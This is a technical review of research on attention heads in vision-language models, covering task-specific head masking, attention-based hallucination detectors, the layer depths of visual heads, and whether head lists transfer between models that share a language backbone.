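Comparisons between tasks usually change the images too. *From Heads to Neurons* (Wang, Hu and Jiang, 2026) avoided this by using 12,000 COCO photos annotated for four tasks. The model answered a question about the photo, transcribed the text inside a blue box, described the photo in one sentence, or judged whether a given caption matched it. Apart from the blue box, only the prompt changed between tasks.

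For each task, they replaced each head's output in turn with the average output of the other heads in its layer and recorded how far the task's score fell. They used 7,000 of the photos to rank the heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In both models, a few heads mattered for each task, and a group of important heads in the middle layers was shared across tasks. The other important heads varied by task, partly in which layers they were in.

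Wang, Hu and Jiang then masked the top 5 to 50 heads, in steps of five. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the damage levelled off at about 28 heads for question answering, 26 for transcription, 30 for captions and 28 for caption matching. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it levelled off at 23 to 25 heads for every task. The tasks therefore need sets of similar size. These sizes don't show whether the sets contain the same heads, and neither do the maps, because they come without overlap counts.

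The same experiment gives some evidence that tasks share components downstream of the attention heads. Wang, Hu and Jiang ranked neurons, the individual units of the feed-forward networks, by how much their contribution to the right answer fell when the task's most important heads were disrupted, and selected the top 1% for each task. Masking neurons that several tasks had in common generally did more damage than masking neurons specific to one task, and the groups that included question answering did the most damage. Captioning was an exception at first, because its most damaging group was tied to transcription. All of the photos contained written text, and after Wang, Hu and Jiang removed it, the most damaging group for captioning became the one shared with question answering. The content of the photos can therefore change which tasks seem to share components.

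There is little evidence on which heads matter for reading text in images. Masking the OCR heads that Baek, Chang and colleagues identified in 2025 harmed box prediction far less than masking the visual retrieval heads did. Nobody has reported the reverse test, which would compare how masking each set affects text reading, and none of Park and colleagues' seven benchmarks is dedicated to reading text. No published result therefore shows how editing visual retrieval heads would affect a product that reads receipts or street signs.

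### What the photograph shows

Even within one task, the important heads vary with the picture. When Kim and colleagues asked models to name the main object in a photo, some heads mattered for almost every photo and others for only a few. They then plotted the head contributions for each photo on a two-dimensional map, using up to 15 photos per object. The photos clustered by object and by kind of object, even when size and position differed. Contributions were also similar across photographs, sketches and clip art.

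Kim and colleagues conclude that the choice of heads depends on the image's meaning and not its appearance. But their results could also reflect the answer word, which changes with the object in this task, because their method measures how much each head raises that word's score. A head that helps to produce "dog" would separate photos of dogs from photos of cars even if the model found both objects with the same heads. A sketch of a dog has the same answer as a photo of one, which would explain why style made no difference. Asking for the colour of different objects that share a colour would distinguish the two explanations.

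Under either explanation, the selection images should cover the objects the product will be used on. Kim and colleagues tested only object naming and say it is uncertain whether their findings extend to tasks such as reasoning and localization.

They also found no significant correlation between a head's attention to the image and its contribution to the answer. In the LLaVA models, many early heads attended strongly to the image but contributed almost nothing to the answer. This is compatible with Park and colleagues' findings, because they score only attention to the correct region.

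### Stable heads, unstable signals

The clearest evidence against transfer concerns the use of attention to detect hallucinations. *Role-Break in Attention Heads* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measured what share of each head's attention went to the system prompt, the image, the user's text and the text the model had already written. The researchers tested LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B on two tasks with the same 500 images. In one, the models wrote captions, and the researchers marked each object word as real or invented. In the other, the researchers supplied both "Yes" and "No" as answers to 9,000 POPE questions and measured attention for each answer.

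A head's normal behaviour, which they call its faithful role, is the average division of its attention over correct words. They measured departures from it as

$$r_{h,s}=\frac{\pi_{h,s}-\mu_{h,s}}{\sigma_{h,s}}$$

where $\pi_{h,s}$ is the share of head $h$'s attention on source $s$ at the current word, and $\mu_{h,s}$ and $\sigma_{h,s}$ are the average and standard deviation of that share over correct words. If a head normally puts 0.30 of its attention on the image, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and now puts 0.15 there, its departure is −3.

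The faithful roles were almost perfectly reproducible. When Wang, Jin and colleagues split the correct words in half, the averages from the two halves had a correlation of at least 0.9999 in all four combinations of model and task. This is partly because the differences between heads were 98 to 853 times as large as the uncertainty in the averages, so almost any two halves would agree on which heads attend most to the image. Each correlation compares two samples of a single task, so it does not show that a head has the same role in captions as in yes/no questions.

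Departures on hallucinated words were also reproducible, though less so. The patterns from two halves of the data had a cosine similarity of 0.76 to 0.996. The 10% of heads with the largest departures in one half accounted for 21% to 33% of the total squared departure in the other, compared with 10% to 12% under a null model. The departures are therefore more concentrated than expected by chance, but still spread over many heads.

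The *direction* of the departures was not stable across tasks. Wang, Jin and colleagues tested whether more attention to the image in each head went with hallucinated words or with correct ones. Heads within one model often showed opposite patterns, and the overall direction reversed between POPE and captions. The other measures they tried, such as the ratio of text attention to image attention, had no stable direction either. A rule such as "low image attention means hallucination" may therefore work in one task and fail in the other.

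On POPE, a "hallucinated" word is a wrong answer that the researchers supplied. LLaVA-1.5-7B answers about 86% of these questions correctly, so the supplied word is usually one that the model would not have given. In captions, the model generated every hallucinated word itself. Some of the reversal may come from this difference and not from the change of task. A cleaner comparison would use only the POPE questions that the model gets wrong on its own.

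Wang, Jin and colleagues also trained linear classifiers to recognise hallucinated words from the departures of all heads. The table gives the AUROC for each model and task before and after they removed part of the information.

| Information available to the classifier | LLaVA-1.5-7B, captions | LLaVA-1.5-7B, POPE | Qwen3-VL-8B, captions | Qwen3-VL-8B, POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every head's departure, with its direction | 0.913 | 0.967 | 0.904 | 0.985 |
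| Departures without their direction | 0.893 | 0.979 | 0.854 | 0.988 |
| Departures shuffled among heads | 0.796 | 0.882 | 0.742 | 0.905 |
| Only the overall size of the departure | 0.555 | 0.866 | 0.675 | 0.890 |

The overall size of the departure is a fairly good warning sign on POPE but nearly useless for LLaVA's captions. The direction of the departure adds information on captions but not on POPE. Shuffling the departures among heads lowers the score everywhere, so the classifier depends on which head departed from its role. Averaging the heads within each layer also loses information, most of all on captions.

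The final detector converts the four shares into three log-ratios per head. Across six models, it averaged an AUROC of 0.97 on yes/no benchmarks and 0.90 on captions. The training and test images came from the same benchmark, so these scores show that the method works in many settings, but not that a trained detector can move from one task to another. The most useful single source of attention was the user's text for both yes/no benchmarks, the image for COCO captions, and the model's own earlier text for M-HalDetect, a second caption benchmark.

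Opposite attention patterns can also occur within a single task. Wang, Jin and colleagues found three clusters among the invented words in LLaVA-1.5-7B's COCO captions. Heads attended unusually strongly to the image in the first cluster, unusually weakly to it in the second, and mainly to the model's own earlier text in the third. Increasing image attention fits the second cluster but could be pointless or harmful for the first.

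The researchers did not mask or edit any heads. They say that the departures could cause the hallucination, result from it, or be a partial attempt to correct it. Their fix doesn't depend on which explanation is right, because it only flips the model's yes/no answer whenever the detector flags it. Across four models, this raised the macro-F1 score (the average of the F1 scores for the two classes) by 2.8 points on POPE and 7.0 points on AMBER, another yes/no benchmark. The net gain on POPE's adversarial split was close to zero. The method can't be used for captions, where a flagged word has no single opposite.

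### Why masking and attention give different answers

Masking shows whether the model depends on a head's output, while the direction of attention shows whether the head attends differently when the answer is wrong. Masking a head can give the same result on several tasks even if the direction of its attention changes with wrong answers on only some of them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a head retrieves object details for both captions and yes/no questions. In captioning, it normally puts 30% of its attention on the image, but only 15% on hallucinated words, when it attends to the caption so far instead. In yes/no questions, it normally puts 10% on the image, but 14% when the answer is wrong, because no object matches the question and its attention spreads over the whole picture. Masking this head would lower accuracy on both tasks, even though its image attention falls during captioning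 errors and rises during yes/no errors.

The head lists also differ because the studies asked different questions. Park and colleagues asked whether a fixed set of 20 heads is needed for other tasks, whereas Schaumlöffel and colleagues asked whether two tasks produce the same ranking of heads. A set of heads can be needed for a second task without ranking near the top for it, especially if that task includes the first as a step, so both findings can be true of the same model.

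Nobody has tested this reconciliation directly. Qwen3-VL-8B would be the natural model to use, because Park and colleagues list its top 20 visual retrieval heads and Wang, Jin and colleagues measured its attention on POPE and captions. One could check whether the departures of those 20 heads reverse between the two tasks, then mask the heads during both. If the departures reversed and masking hurt performance on both tasks, the reconciliation would hold at least for that model.

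An engineer can reuse a head list as candidates for a new task and test those heads by masking them. Thresholds, normal attention values and the direction of an edit should come from the new task. That takes little labelled data. Wang, Jin and colleagues recovered most of their detector's performance with a few hundred correct words and a few hundred hallucinated ones, all labelled.

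## Whether the heads lie in the middle layers

Knowing roughly which layers to search makes the heads easier to find. Many papers suggest the middle layers, and most published head positions fit that advice. But Bi and colleagues found that masking heads in the first third of the layers did by far the most damage, and studies use "middle" for quite different ranges.

### Published positions as relative depth

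Layer 17 has a relative depth (its number divided by the number of layers) of 0.61 in a 28-layer model, well past halfway, but 0.47 in a 36-layer model, just short of halfway.

The table converts positions from three studies. Park, Choi and colleagues list their 20 best visual retrieval heads for each of four models. Schaumlöffel and colleagues give the layers containing most of the heads that can restore a removed object when their output is copied from the original photo. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied whole layers in *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models* and give the range where they think an object word collects its information from the image. Layer numbers start at 0.

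| Model (layers) | What the study located | Source | Layers | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (28) | Visual retrieval heads, RefCOCO | Park and colleagues | 14–19 | 0.50–0.68 |
| InternVL3-8B (28) | Same | Park and colleagues | 14–20 | 0.50–0.71 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (36) | Same | Park and colleagues | 17–23 | 0.47–0.64 |
| InternVL3.5-8B (36) | Same | Park and colleagues | 17–24 | 0.47–0.67 |
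| InternVL3.5-8B (36) | Heads that restore an object | Schaumlöffel and colleagues | 16–22 | 0.44–0.61 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (32) | Same | Schaumlöffel and colleagues | 11–16 | 0.34–0.50 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (32) | Layers that collect image information | Jiang, Chen and colleagues | 5–18 | 0.16–0.56 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B (40) | Same | Jiang, Chen and colleagues | 5–18 | 0.13–0.45 |
| Shikra-7B (32) | Same | Jiang, Chen and colleagues | 3–13 | 0.09–0.41 |
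| MiniGPT-4-7B (32) | Same | Jiang, Chen and colleagues | 3–14 | 0.09–0.44 |

The visual retrieval heads are at similar depths in all four models and on all five benchmarks. Park and colleagues publish a list of heads for each of the 20 model-benchmark pairs, and every head listed has a relative depth between 0.47 and 0.75. However, the four models use only two language backbones, so this is closer to two observations than to four.

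InternVL3.5-8B appears twice in the table. Park and colleagues ranked its heads by attention to the correct box, and Schaumlöffel and colleagues ranked them by the effect of copying their output, yet the two layer ranges nearly coincide. This is good evidence that the heads for locating objects are in the middle layers of this model.

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, Schaumlöffel and colleagues' method points to earlier layers. The range 0.47–0.71 from the first four rows corresponds to layers 15 to 22 in this model, so searching only those layers would miss four of the six in which they found most of the important heads.

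### What happens in the "middle" layers

Jiang, Chen and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 2,000 COCO photos, which gave them 4,397 real and 1,842 invented object words. They measured each head's attention to the image for the real words, and it stayed high from layer 5 to layer 26. Their "middle" therefore covers 22 of the model's 32 layers, all but the first five and the last five.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues divide layers 5 to 26 into two stages. In layers 5 to 18, the attention heads add little to the probability of the object word, and the image tokens' hidden states decode into words that have little to do with the picture. In layers 19 to 26, the heads add more and the decoded words fit the picture. They infer that the model first gathers image information at the object word and then interprets it, though they acknowledge that the stage boundaries are somewhat subjective.

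Invented words got less attention to the image in the first of these ranges. With $a^h$ as the image attention of head $h$ and 32 heads per layer, the measure is

$$V=\frac{1}{32}\sum_{l=5}^{18}\ \sum_{h\in\text{layer }l}a^h$$

The share of attention on the image, summed over 14 layers, averaged 1.70 for real words and 1.25 for invented ones. An average head in these layers therefore put about 12% of its attention on the image for a real word and 9% for an invented one. This difference helps detect invented objects in captions (AUROC 0.74), but such differences can reverse when the task changes to yes/no questions.

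They also tested whether these layers are special, in two ways. They trained small classifiers to recognise invented words from the image attention of every head in a range of layers. Then they increased the model's attention to the image in one range at a time and counted the captions that contained an invented object. The increase applies to every head in a layer. For image token $j$, it raises the match score $s^h_j$, from which the head computes its attention weights:

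$$s^h_j\ \leftarrow\ s^h_j+\alpha\,\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h'}\bigl|s^{h'}_j\bigr|$$

$H$ is the number of heads in the layer, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Tokens with large scores across many heads get the biggest boost.

| Layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B | Classifier AUROC | Captions with an invented object (%) | Object F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | – | 53.0 | 76.7 |
| 0–4 | 0.896 | 31.0 | 77.1 |
| 5–18 | 0.902 | 25.0 | 76.1 |
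| 19–26 | 0.873 | 53.4 | 77.5 |
| 27–31 | 0.843 | 53.4 | 77.2 |

Jiang, Chen and colleagues conclude that layers 5 to 18 matter most. But the first five layers did nearly as well on both tests with only 160 heads, compared with 448 in layers 5 to 18. Layers 19 to 26, which also belong to the "middle", had no effect on hallucination.

The comparison also uses a single strength, $\alpha=0.5$, and the fix is extremely sensitive to it. When applied to layers 5 to 18 at a strength of 0.4, it left an invented object in 41.6% of captions. At 0.6, that fell to 1.0%, but the object F1 also fell to 49.3, so the captions were nearly useless. A different strength might have put the first five layers ahead. The experiment does show that more attention to the image helps in the first 60% of this model and not after that, but this doesn't single out the middle layers.

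### Hallucination-driving heads lie deeper

Yang and colleagues found the heads that drive hallucination mostly in the middle and deeper layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B, and in the latter half of MiniGPT-4. Jiang, Wu and colleagues, who studied false premises, found the relevant heads in the middle-to-deep layers of all five of their models. Neither study gives a range of layer numbers, so their results can't go into the table.

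In both studies, the heads with the opposite effect are in the same part of the model. Yang and colleagues' 20 heads that most strongly favour real objects over invented ones also lie mainly in the middle and deeper layers, as do the heads that resist a false premise. A head's layer therefore doesn't show whether to weaken it or leave it alone, and weakening a whole block of layers would affect both kinds.

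Jiang, Wu and colleagues also found that the driving effects are spread over more layers and heads than the resisting effects. The five strongest heads account for 27.2% of the total resisting effect but only 14.0% of the total driving effect. A search limited to a few layers is therefore likely to miss part of what drives the error.

### Masking one third of the layers at a time

Bi and colleagues divided two LLaVA models into thirds by depth. In each third, they masked the 20 heads that ranked highest for reading the image and, separately, 20 random heads. The table gives the drop in POPE accuracy in percentage points.

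| Third of the layers | LLaVA-1.5-7B, top 20 | LLaVA-1.5-7B, random 20 | LLaVA-1.6-7B, top 20 | LLaVA-1.6-7B, random 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 28.2 | 4.0 | 29.7 | 2.3 |
| Middle | 15.3 | 2.9 | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| Last | 7.2 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.2 |

The order was the same on two other benchmarks, MMBench (general multiple-choice questions) and Q-Bench (image quality). On MMBench, LLaVA-1.5-7B lost 24.4, 11.9 and 6.6 points.

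The ranking of the thirds, which holds in all six combinations of model and benchmark, is more reliable than the size of the drop reported for each model. Bi and colleagues published a second set of results, in which they masked more and more heads of the first third, and the unmasked models' scores differ between the two sets. LLaVA-1.6-7B starts at 79.7% on POPE in one set and at 85.3% in the other. Masking its top 20 early heads lowers its score by 29.7 points in one and 41.5 in the other. The starting scores for LLaVA-1.5-7B in the first set almost exactly match those for LLaVA-1.6-7B in the second, so the columns may be mislabeled. Some drops also appear twice in the LLaVA-1.6 column, once for the top heads and once for other heads.

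Some of the conflict with the "middle layers" account is only a difference in terminology. In a 32-layer model, Bi and colleagues' first third covers roughly layers 0 to 10. That includes six of the 14 layers in which Jiang, Chen and colleagues place the gathering of image information, and most of the corresponding range for Shikra and MiniGPT-4. However, the heads that Schaumlöffel and colleagues found in LLaVA-1.5-7B begin at layer 11, and there is still disagreement about what the heads before that layer do.

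### Why early heads might look so important

The scoring formula that Bi and colleagues proposed gives early layers a bonus, but this can't explain why the first third came out ahead, even if they used the formula to pick the 20 heads, which they don't say outright. They ranked heads separately within each third and masked 20 from each, so no head could displace one from another third.

The bonus could still change which heads represent the first third. With $k=\epsilon=1$, for example, its main term, $k/(l+\epsilon)$, falls from 1 in layer 0 to 0.5 in layer 1 and 0.09 in layer 10, so the first third's top 20 heads could come largely from the very first layers. In the last third, the term only falls from about 0.04 to 0.03, which would hardly affect the selection.

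This matters if heads in the first layers do general work that every task needs, such as combining pieces of words. Masking them would then damage answers about images without showing that they read images. Several results point that way:

- In the second set of results, LLaVA-1.5-7B's POPE accuracy was 15.6% with the top 50 early heads masked. This is far below chance, so the model had probably stopped answering properly.
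- Other early heads were also essential in large numbers. Masking 50 heads outside the top group cost only 2.8 points, but masking 80 cost 55.4 and masking 100 cost 74.1. In the last third, Bi and colleagues could remove up to 100 heads without much effect.
- Many early heads contributed almost nothing to the answer when Kim and colleagues cut off only their access to the image.

The third result is the most informative because one study zeroes heads, which removes everything they do at every position, while the other cuts only their access to the image. If early heads matter in the first test but not in the second, they probably matter for something other than reading the image. However, Kim and colleagues asked for the name of an object rather than a yes or no, so the task may explain part of the difference.

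General processing can't fully explain the damage either, because masking random early heads did far less damage than masking the selected ones. Running the same masks on a text-only benchmark would show whether this difference is related to images, but all three of Bi and colleagues' benchmarks use images.

### Why other methods find few early heads

Several selection rules would miss early heads even if these heads were essential for vision. Kang and colleagues exclude the first two layers before ranking heads. Park and colleagues measure attention from the tokens of the reply to the correct box, so their score doesn't reflect whether a head passes information between image tokens. In a fine-tuning experiment, they also drew their random control heads from every layer except the first. They don't give a reason, but it may be that masking first-layer heads does indiscriminate damage.

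The rules based on effects can miss heads in a similar way. Yang and colleagues subtract a head's effect on real objects from its effect on invented ones. If an early head raises the probability of every object word by 0.01, its score is zero, however much the model needs it.

Jiang, Wu and colleagues compare a misleading question with a neutral one about the same image. In a model that receives the image before the question, the hidden states of the image tokens are identical in both runs, because the inputs differ only after the image. Copying a head's output at those tokens from one run to the other therefore changes nothing. An early head that only prepares the image tokens would score zero, even though the model might get no information from the image without it.

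This blind spot is mostly an advantage for someone who wants to reduce hallucination, because a head that every answer depends on is a poor target for an edit. But it also makes the absence of early heads from these lists weak evidence that visual processing starts in the middle layers.

### Depth changes with the model and the task

Schaumlöffel and colleagues blocked attention to the object's tokens in groups of four layers, and found that the layers where this did the most harm differed between models, even with the same method. They were the early to middle layers in the LLaVA models and the middle to later layers in InternVL3.5-8B.

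They also trained a linear classifier on each layer to predict where in the picture an image token belongs. It did best at layer 12 in LLaVA-1.5-7B (relative depth 0.38), layer 13 in LLaVA-1.5-13B (0.33) and layer 7 in InternVL3.5-8B (0.19). In the LLaVA models, these are about the same layers where blocking attention hurt localization most. In InternVL3.5-8B, the best layer comes nine layers before the main localization heads begin. An engineer therefore can't assume that the depths found in one model will hold in another.

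Bi and colleagues report that image attention peaks in the middle layers of the 7B and 13B LLaVA models but later in a 3.8B model. They suspect that a small model has less capacity and so has to do more of its processing in the last layers. The small model also has a different language backbone (Phi-3), so its size may not be the reason.

Depth also varies within one model, depending on the task. Bi and colleagues converted the model's hidden state into words at each layer and tracked the rank of its final answer. The answer kept changing through the middle layers on counting questions, but settled within the first few layers on POPE, MMBench and two other benchmarks. They take this to mean that counting makes the model look at the image twice. The early settling would also help explain why early heads mattered so much in their masking test, which used benchmarks where the answer settled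 early. On yes/no questions, though, an early "Yes" may reflect only the expected answer format or a bias toward yes, before the model has used any information from the image.

Depth also depended on the task in Schaumlöffel and colleagues' ranking. The heads for recognising an object were spread over earlier and intermediate layers, while the heads for locating it were more concentrated. Wang, Hu and Jiang found two clusters of neurons in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one in layers 10 to 20 and one after layer 25. Judging whether a caption matches a photo relied more on the first cluster, while answering questions, transcribing text and writing captions relied more on the second. These neuron results are only indirect evidence about heads. Wang, Hu and Jiang's score also counts what a neuron adds directly to the answer, which probably favours late layers.

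### Narrowing the search

Knowing which layers contain the heads saves work only with some selection rules. An attention rule scores every head in a single run, so skipping layers saves almost nothing. A rule that masks one head at a time needs 1,024 runs per image for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Limiting the search to layers 11 to 16 reduces this to 192, but there is a large risk that those are the wrong layers.

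Testing which layers matter in the model being used is better than taking them from a paper. Blocking attention to the image in groups of four layers takes eight runs for a 32-layer model, and an engineer can then search for heads in the groups that mattered. Groups are better than single layers because Schaumlöffel and colleagues saw smaller effects when they blocked one layer at a time. The model seems to collect information about an object over several layers, so blocking one does little harm. The test should use the product's task and answer format.

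Knowing the right layers is not enough to identify the right heads. Layers 14 to 19 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B contain 168 heads, of which 20 are on the RefCOCO list, so 20 heads drawn at random from these layers would include two or three of them on average. Neighbouring layers can also differ sharply. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B share a backbone, and their RefCOCO lists each include three heads from layer 14, and six and eight respectively from layer 16. None of the ten lists for these two models includes a head from layer 15. In Bi and colleagues' experiment, masking random heads in the middle third of the layers did far less damage than masking the selected heads from the same layers.

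## Changing the vision encoder while keeping the language backbone

Two vision-language models built on the same language backbone mostly use the same head positions to find an object in an image, even when their vision encoders differ. In the published lists, such pairs share 14 to 18 of their top 20 heads. This evidence is limited mainly because none of the comparisons changes the encoder alone, and because a head that both models share can matter much more in one than in the other.

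### Why positions can survive

A vision-language model starts from the weights of a text model whose attention heads already have functions, such as finding the passage that a question refers to. Training on images adjusts those weights, and a head that already finds the relevant words may need only a small change to find the relevant image tokens. Two vision-language models built from the same text model start with the same function at layer 21, head 10, whichever vision encoder they use. Separately pretrained text models have no such common starting point.

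*Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* tests part of this explanation by comparing Qwen3-8B, a text model, with Qwen3-VL-8B, the vision-language model built on it. It scores each head by the attention from a question's words to the text that holds the answer, over 128 questions. Of the top 58 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B (5% of all heads), 46 are also in the top 58 of Qwen3-8B, while two unrelated lists would share about three. Instruction tuning alone also changes the top heads little, since Gemma3-12B shares 34 of its top 39 with its pretrained version.

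However, these heads look up text, and the same comparison is impossible for images because Qwen3-8B can't receive any. In six vision-language models, the lists of text and image retrieval heads shared only about half their heads on average (range 18% to 64%). The other image heads may have had a different function in the text model. Text lookup also poorly explains the heads that place bounding boxes, since masking text retrieval heads harms box prediction far less than masking visual retrieval heads.

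### Three pairs with the same backbone

Park, Choi and colleagues compared visual retrieval heads in three pairs of models, each sharing a language backbone. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B use Qwen2.5-7B; Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B use Qwen3-8B; and Magma-8B and LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B use a Llama-3 backbone. Within each pair, the encoder, the projector and the instruction tuning all differ. The Qwen models use Qwen's own encoder, while the InternVL models use InternViT-300M. Qwen3-VL-8B also uses DeepStack, which feeds features from several encoder layers into the early layers of the language model.

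The published top-20 lists for the Qwen and InternVL models give these overlaps:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO | 15 | 18 |
| RefCOCO+ | 16 | 18 |
| RefCOCOg | 14 | 16 |
| Toloka | 16 | 15 |
| RefSpatialBench | 16 | 15 |
| Expected by chance | 0.51 | 0.35 |

Much of the overlap remains after accounting for the layers the heads are in. For the RefCOCO lists, the layer-matched overlap expected by chance is 3.7 heads on the Qwen2.5 backbone and 2.2 on the Qwen3 backbone.

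Changing the model alters the list of heads about as much as changing the kind of phrase. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's RefCOCO list shares 15 heads with InternVL3-8B's and 15 with its own RefSpatialBench list. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the figures are 18 and 17.

The head positions seem to depend on the backbone and not on the encoder. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B have the same type of encoder and projector but different backbones, and their RefCOCO lists share no heads.

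Models that share a language backbone agree most on their highest-ranked heads. On RefCOCO, the top nine heads of Qwen3-VL-8B are also the top nine of InternVL3.5-8B, in a different order. They include layer 21, head 10, which Park, Yu and colleagues found at the top of both models' rankings when a prompt contained several images. Eleven heads appear on all ten lists for the Qwen2.5 backbone, and 13 on all ten for the Qwen3 backbone. These recurring heads are the safest candidates for an engineer who wants to use one model's list to edit another model with the same backbone.

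Some of the disagreements are also consistent, so they are unlikely to be noise. Layer 17, head 18 ranks tenth or eleventh in Qwen2.5-VL-7B on all five benchmarks but is never in InternVL3-8B's top 20. Layer 23, head 13 is on all five lists for Qwen3-VL-8B and on none for InternVL3.5-8B, while the reverse is true of layer 24, head 13.

### Masking heads found in the other model

Park and colleagues then masked the heads in one model that were at the same positions as those found in the other. The table shows RefCOCO accuracy (%) for the Llama-3 pair.

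| Heads masked | Magma-8B | LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8 | 85.8 |
| 20 random heads | 64.0 | 77.8 |
| The model's own top 20 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| The other model's top 20 | 0.0 | 5.8 |

In LLaVA-NeXT, masking the borrowed heads does almost exactly as much damage as masking the model's own (transfer index $T$ = 0.99). In Magma it does more ($T$ = 1.14). Magma scores 0.0% with the borrowed heads masked and 7.8% with its own masked, a gap too large to be chance with 500 test examples. One explanation is that ranking by attention misses some of the heads that Magma depends on most, and the list from LLaVA-NeXT happens to include them. Another is that masking the borrowed heads stops Magma from writing valid boxes at all, since a model that writes valid boxes in the wrong places should still get an occasional one right, as Magma did with its own heads masked. Park and colleagues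 counted replies that did not parse only for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so their count can't rule this out. The 0.0% is therefore weaker evidence of transfer in Magma than it appears.

For the other two pairs, Park and colleagues report that masking the heads listed for one model affects the other almost as much as masking its own. The overlap between the lists mostly explains this. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's list contains all ten of InternVL3-8B's strongest heads, and masking those ten alone leaves InternVL3-8B with 12.4%. The Llama-3 pair has no published lists, so cross-masking is the main evidence there.

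The random heads are a weak control because they can come from any layer, not just the layers that contain the selected heads. Heads selected in a model with an unrelated backbone would be a better comparison, because they would come from a similar range of layers and serve the same kind of function in their own model. Still, the choice of layers is unlikely to explain a fall from 85.8% to 5.8%. When Bi and colleagues masked 20 random heads from the middle third of two LLaVA models, POPE accuracy fell by less than three points.

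### Shared heads can matter more in one model

Two models can use nearly the same heads but depend on them to different degrees. On RefCOCO, the top ten heads of Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B differ in only one head (layer 22, head 4 in Qwen3-VL-8B and layer 20, head 17 in InternVL3.5-8B). Yet masking each model's top ten reduces accuracy to 33.4% in Qwen3-VL-8B and 64.5% in InternVL3.5-8B. Either InternVL3.5-8B has more heads that can take over, or layer 22, head 4 is unusually important. Masking Qwen3-VL-8B's top ten in InternVL3.5-8B would help distinguish these explanations.

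The other pair differs most when fewer heads are masked. Masking the top five leaves 79.3% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 50.7% in InternVL3-8B, but both fall below 10% when 20 are masked.

Steering experiments point the same way. Gandikota and Bau (2026), in *Gaze Heads*, looked for heads that attend to whatever part of an image the model is describing. They showed models strips of six comic panels, asked what was happening in panel $k$, and scored each head by

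$$G_h=\frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6}A^h_{k,k}$$

where $A^h_{k,j}$ is the attention from the last prompt token to panel $j$ when the question is about panel $k$. They then forced the best heads to put all their image attention on one chosen panel and had a language model judge which panel the answer described. Guessing would score 16.7%.

With the selected heads redirected, at the best number of heads for each model, the answer matched the chosen panel 83.1% of the time in Qwen3-VL-8B (100 heads) and 62.7% in InternVL3.5-8B (140 heads). Redirecting heads outside the selected set gave 14.6% and 31.0%, respectively. The selected heads' advantage was about 69 points in Qwen3-VL-8B and 32 in InternVL3.5-8B, although the two models share a language backbone. An engineer can reuse the list of heads between such models, but should retune the number of heads and the strength of the edit.

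### Hallucination-driving heads and the text-only model

According to two studies of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the heads that drive hallucination also resemble those of the text model. Yang and colleagues gave LLaVA and its base model, Vicuna-7B, the same question and reply, replacing the image with a placeholder for Vicuna. They compared how each head attended among the words of the reply in the two models. The cosine similarity was 0.84 for the head that contributes most to hallucination and 0.63 for the head at the opposite end of the ranking. The same comparison between MiniGPT-4 and its base model, Llama-2-7B, gave 0.93 and 0.59.

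These figures describe one head per group. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Attention Imbalance Rectification*, averaged over 20 heads per group and found a smaller gap between LLaVA and Vicuna, 0.81 against 0.69. They selected heads with a version of Yang and colleagues' contrastive score that divides by the spread of the effects. The hallucination-driving heads they selected put 5.1 times as much attention on text as on the image, close to the 4.75 in the earlier study.

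Part of the gap may come from the method. Suppose a head compares words in exactly the same way in both models, but in LLaVA it puts none of its attention on the image at one word and 90% at the next. Vicuna has no image, so there the 90% goes to the words. If the head's attention is equally concentrated at both words, the cosine similarity is only 0.77, although the head reads text the same way in both models. Heads at the opposite end of the ranking put more of their attention on the image, so this effect probably lowers their similarity more.

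Yang and colleagues also followed heads through training. They repeated LLaVA's instruction tuning, which uses 665,000 samples, and measured how far each head's attention map moved from its starting point with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$D(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_j P_j\log\frac{P_j}{M_j}+\tfrac12\sum_j Q_j\log\frac{Q_j}{M_j},\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

$P$ and $Q$ are the attention weights before and after tuning, and the divergence is 0 if they are identical. The top three hallucination-driving heads changed noticeably more slowly than the three heads at the other end of the ranking. This comparison is better evidence of inheritance than the similarity scores, because it measures the model against its own earlier state, but it covers only six heads.

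These heads change slowly under ordinary training, but targeted training can change them faster. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned 30 of them, together with the model's output layer, for 200 steps with a penalty on attention to text. The share of captions with an invented object fell from 51.8% to 35.0%, compared with 56.3% when they fine-tuned all of the model's parameters. After targeted training like this, the heads at the familiar positions might no longer need the fix.

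Neither study tests whether heads at the same positions drive hallucination in two models with different encoders. The two models in Yang and colleagues' study would allow a first test. Their MiniGPT-4 uses Llama 2 as its backbone, and LLaVA-1.5 uses Vicuna-1.5, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2. The encoders and connectors are very different, with LLaVA-1.5 passing 576 image tokens to the backbone and MiniGPT-4 only 32. Counting the heads that appear in both top-20 lists, and then masking each list in the other model, would show whether a hallucination fix transfers between the models.

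### Separating the encoder from the projector and the tuning

In all three of Park and colleagues' pairs, the encoder, projector and tuning change together. This is only a minor problem for the claim that head positions survive, because heads that stay the same through all three changes would probably also survive a new encoder alone. It is a serious problem for explaining the differences, because these pairs can't show whether layer 17, head 18 matters in Qwen2.5-VL-7B because of its encoder, projector or tuning data. Bi and colleagues report that the location of visual heads varies with the training strategy as well as the model, so the tuning can't be ruled out.

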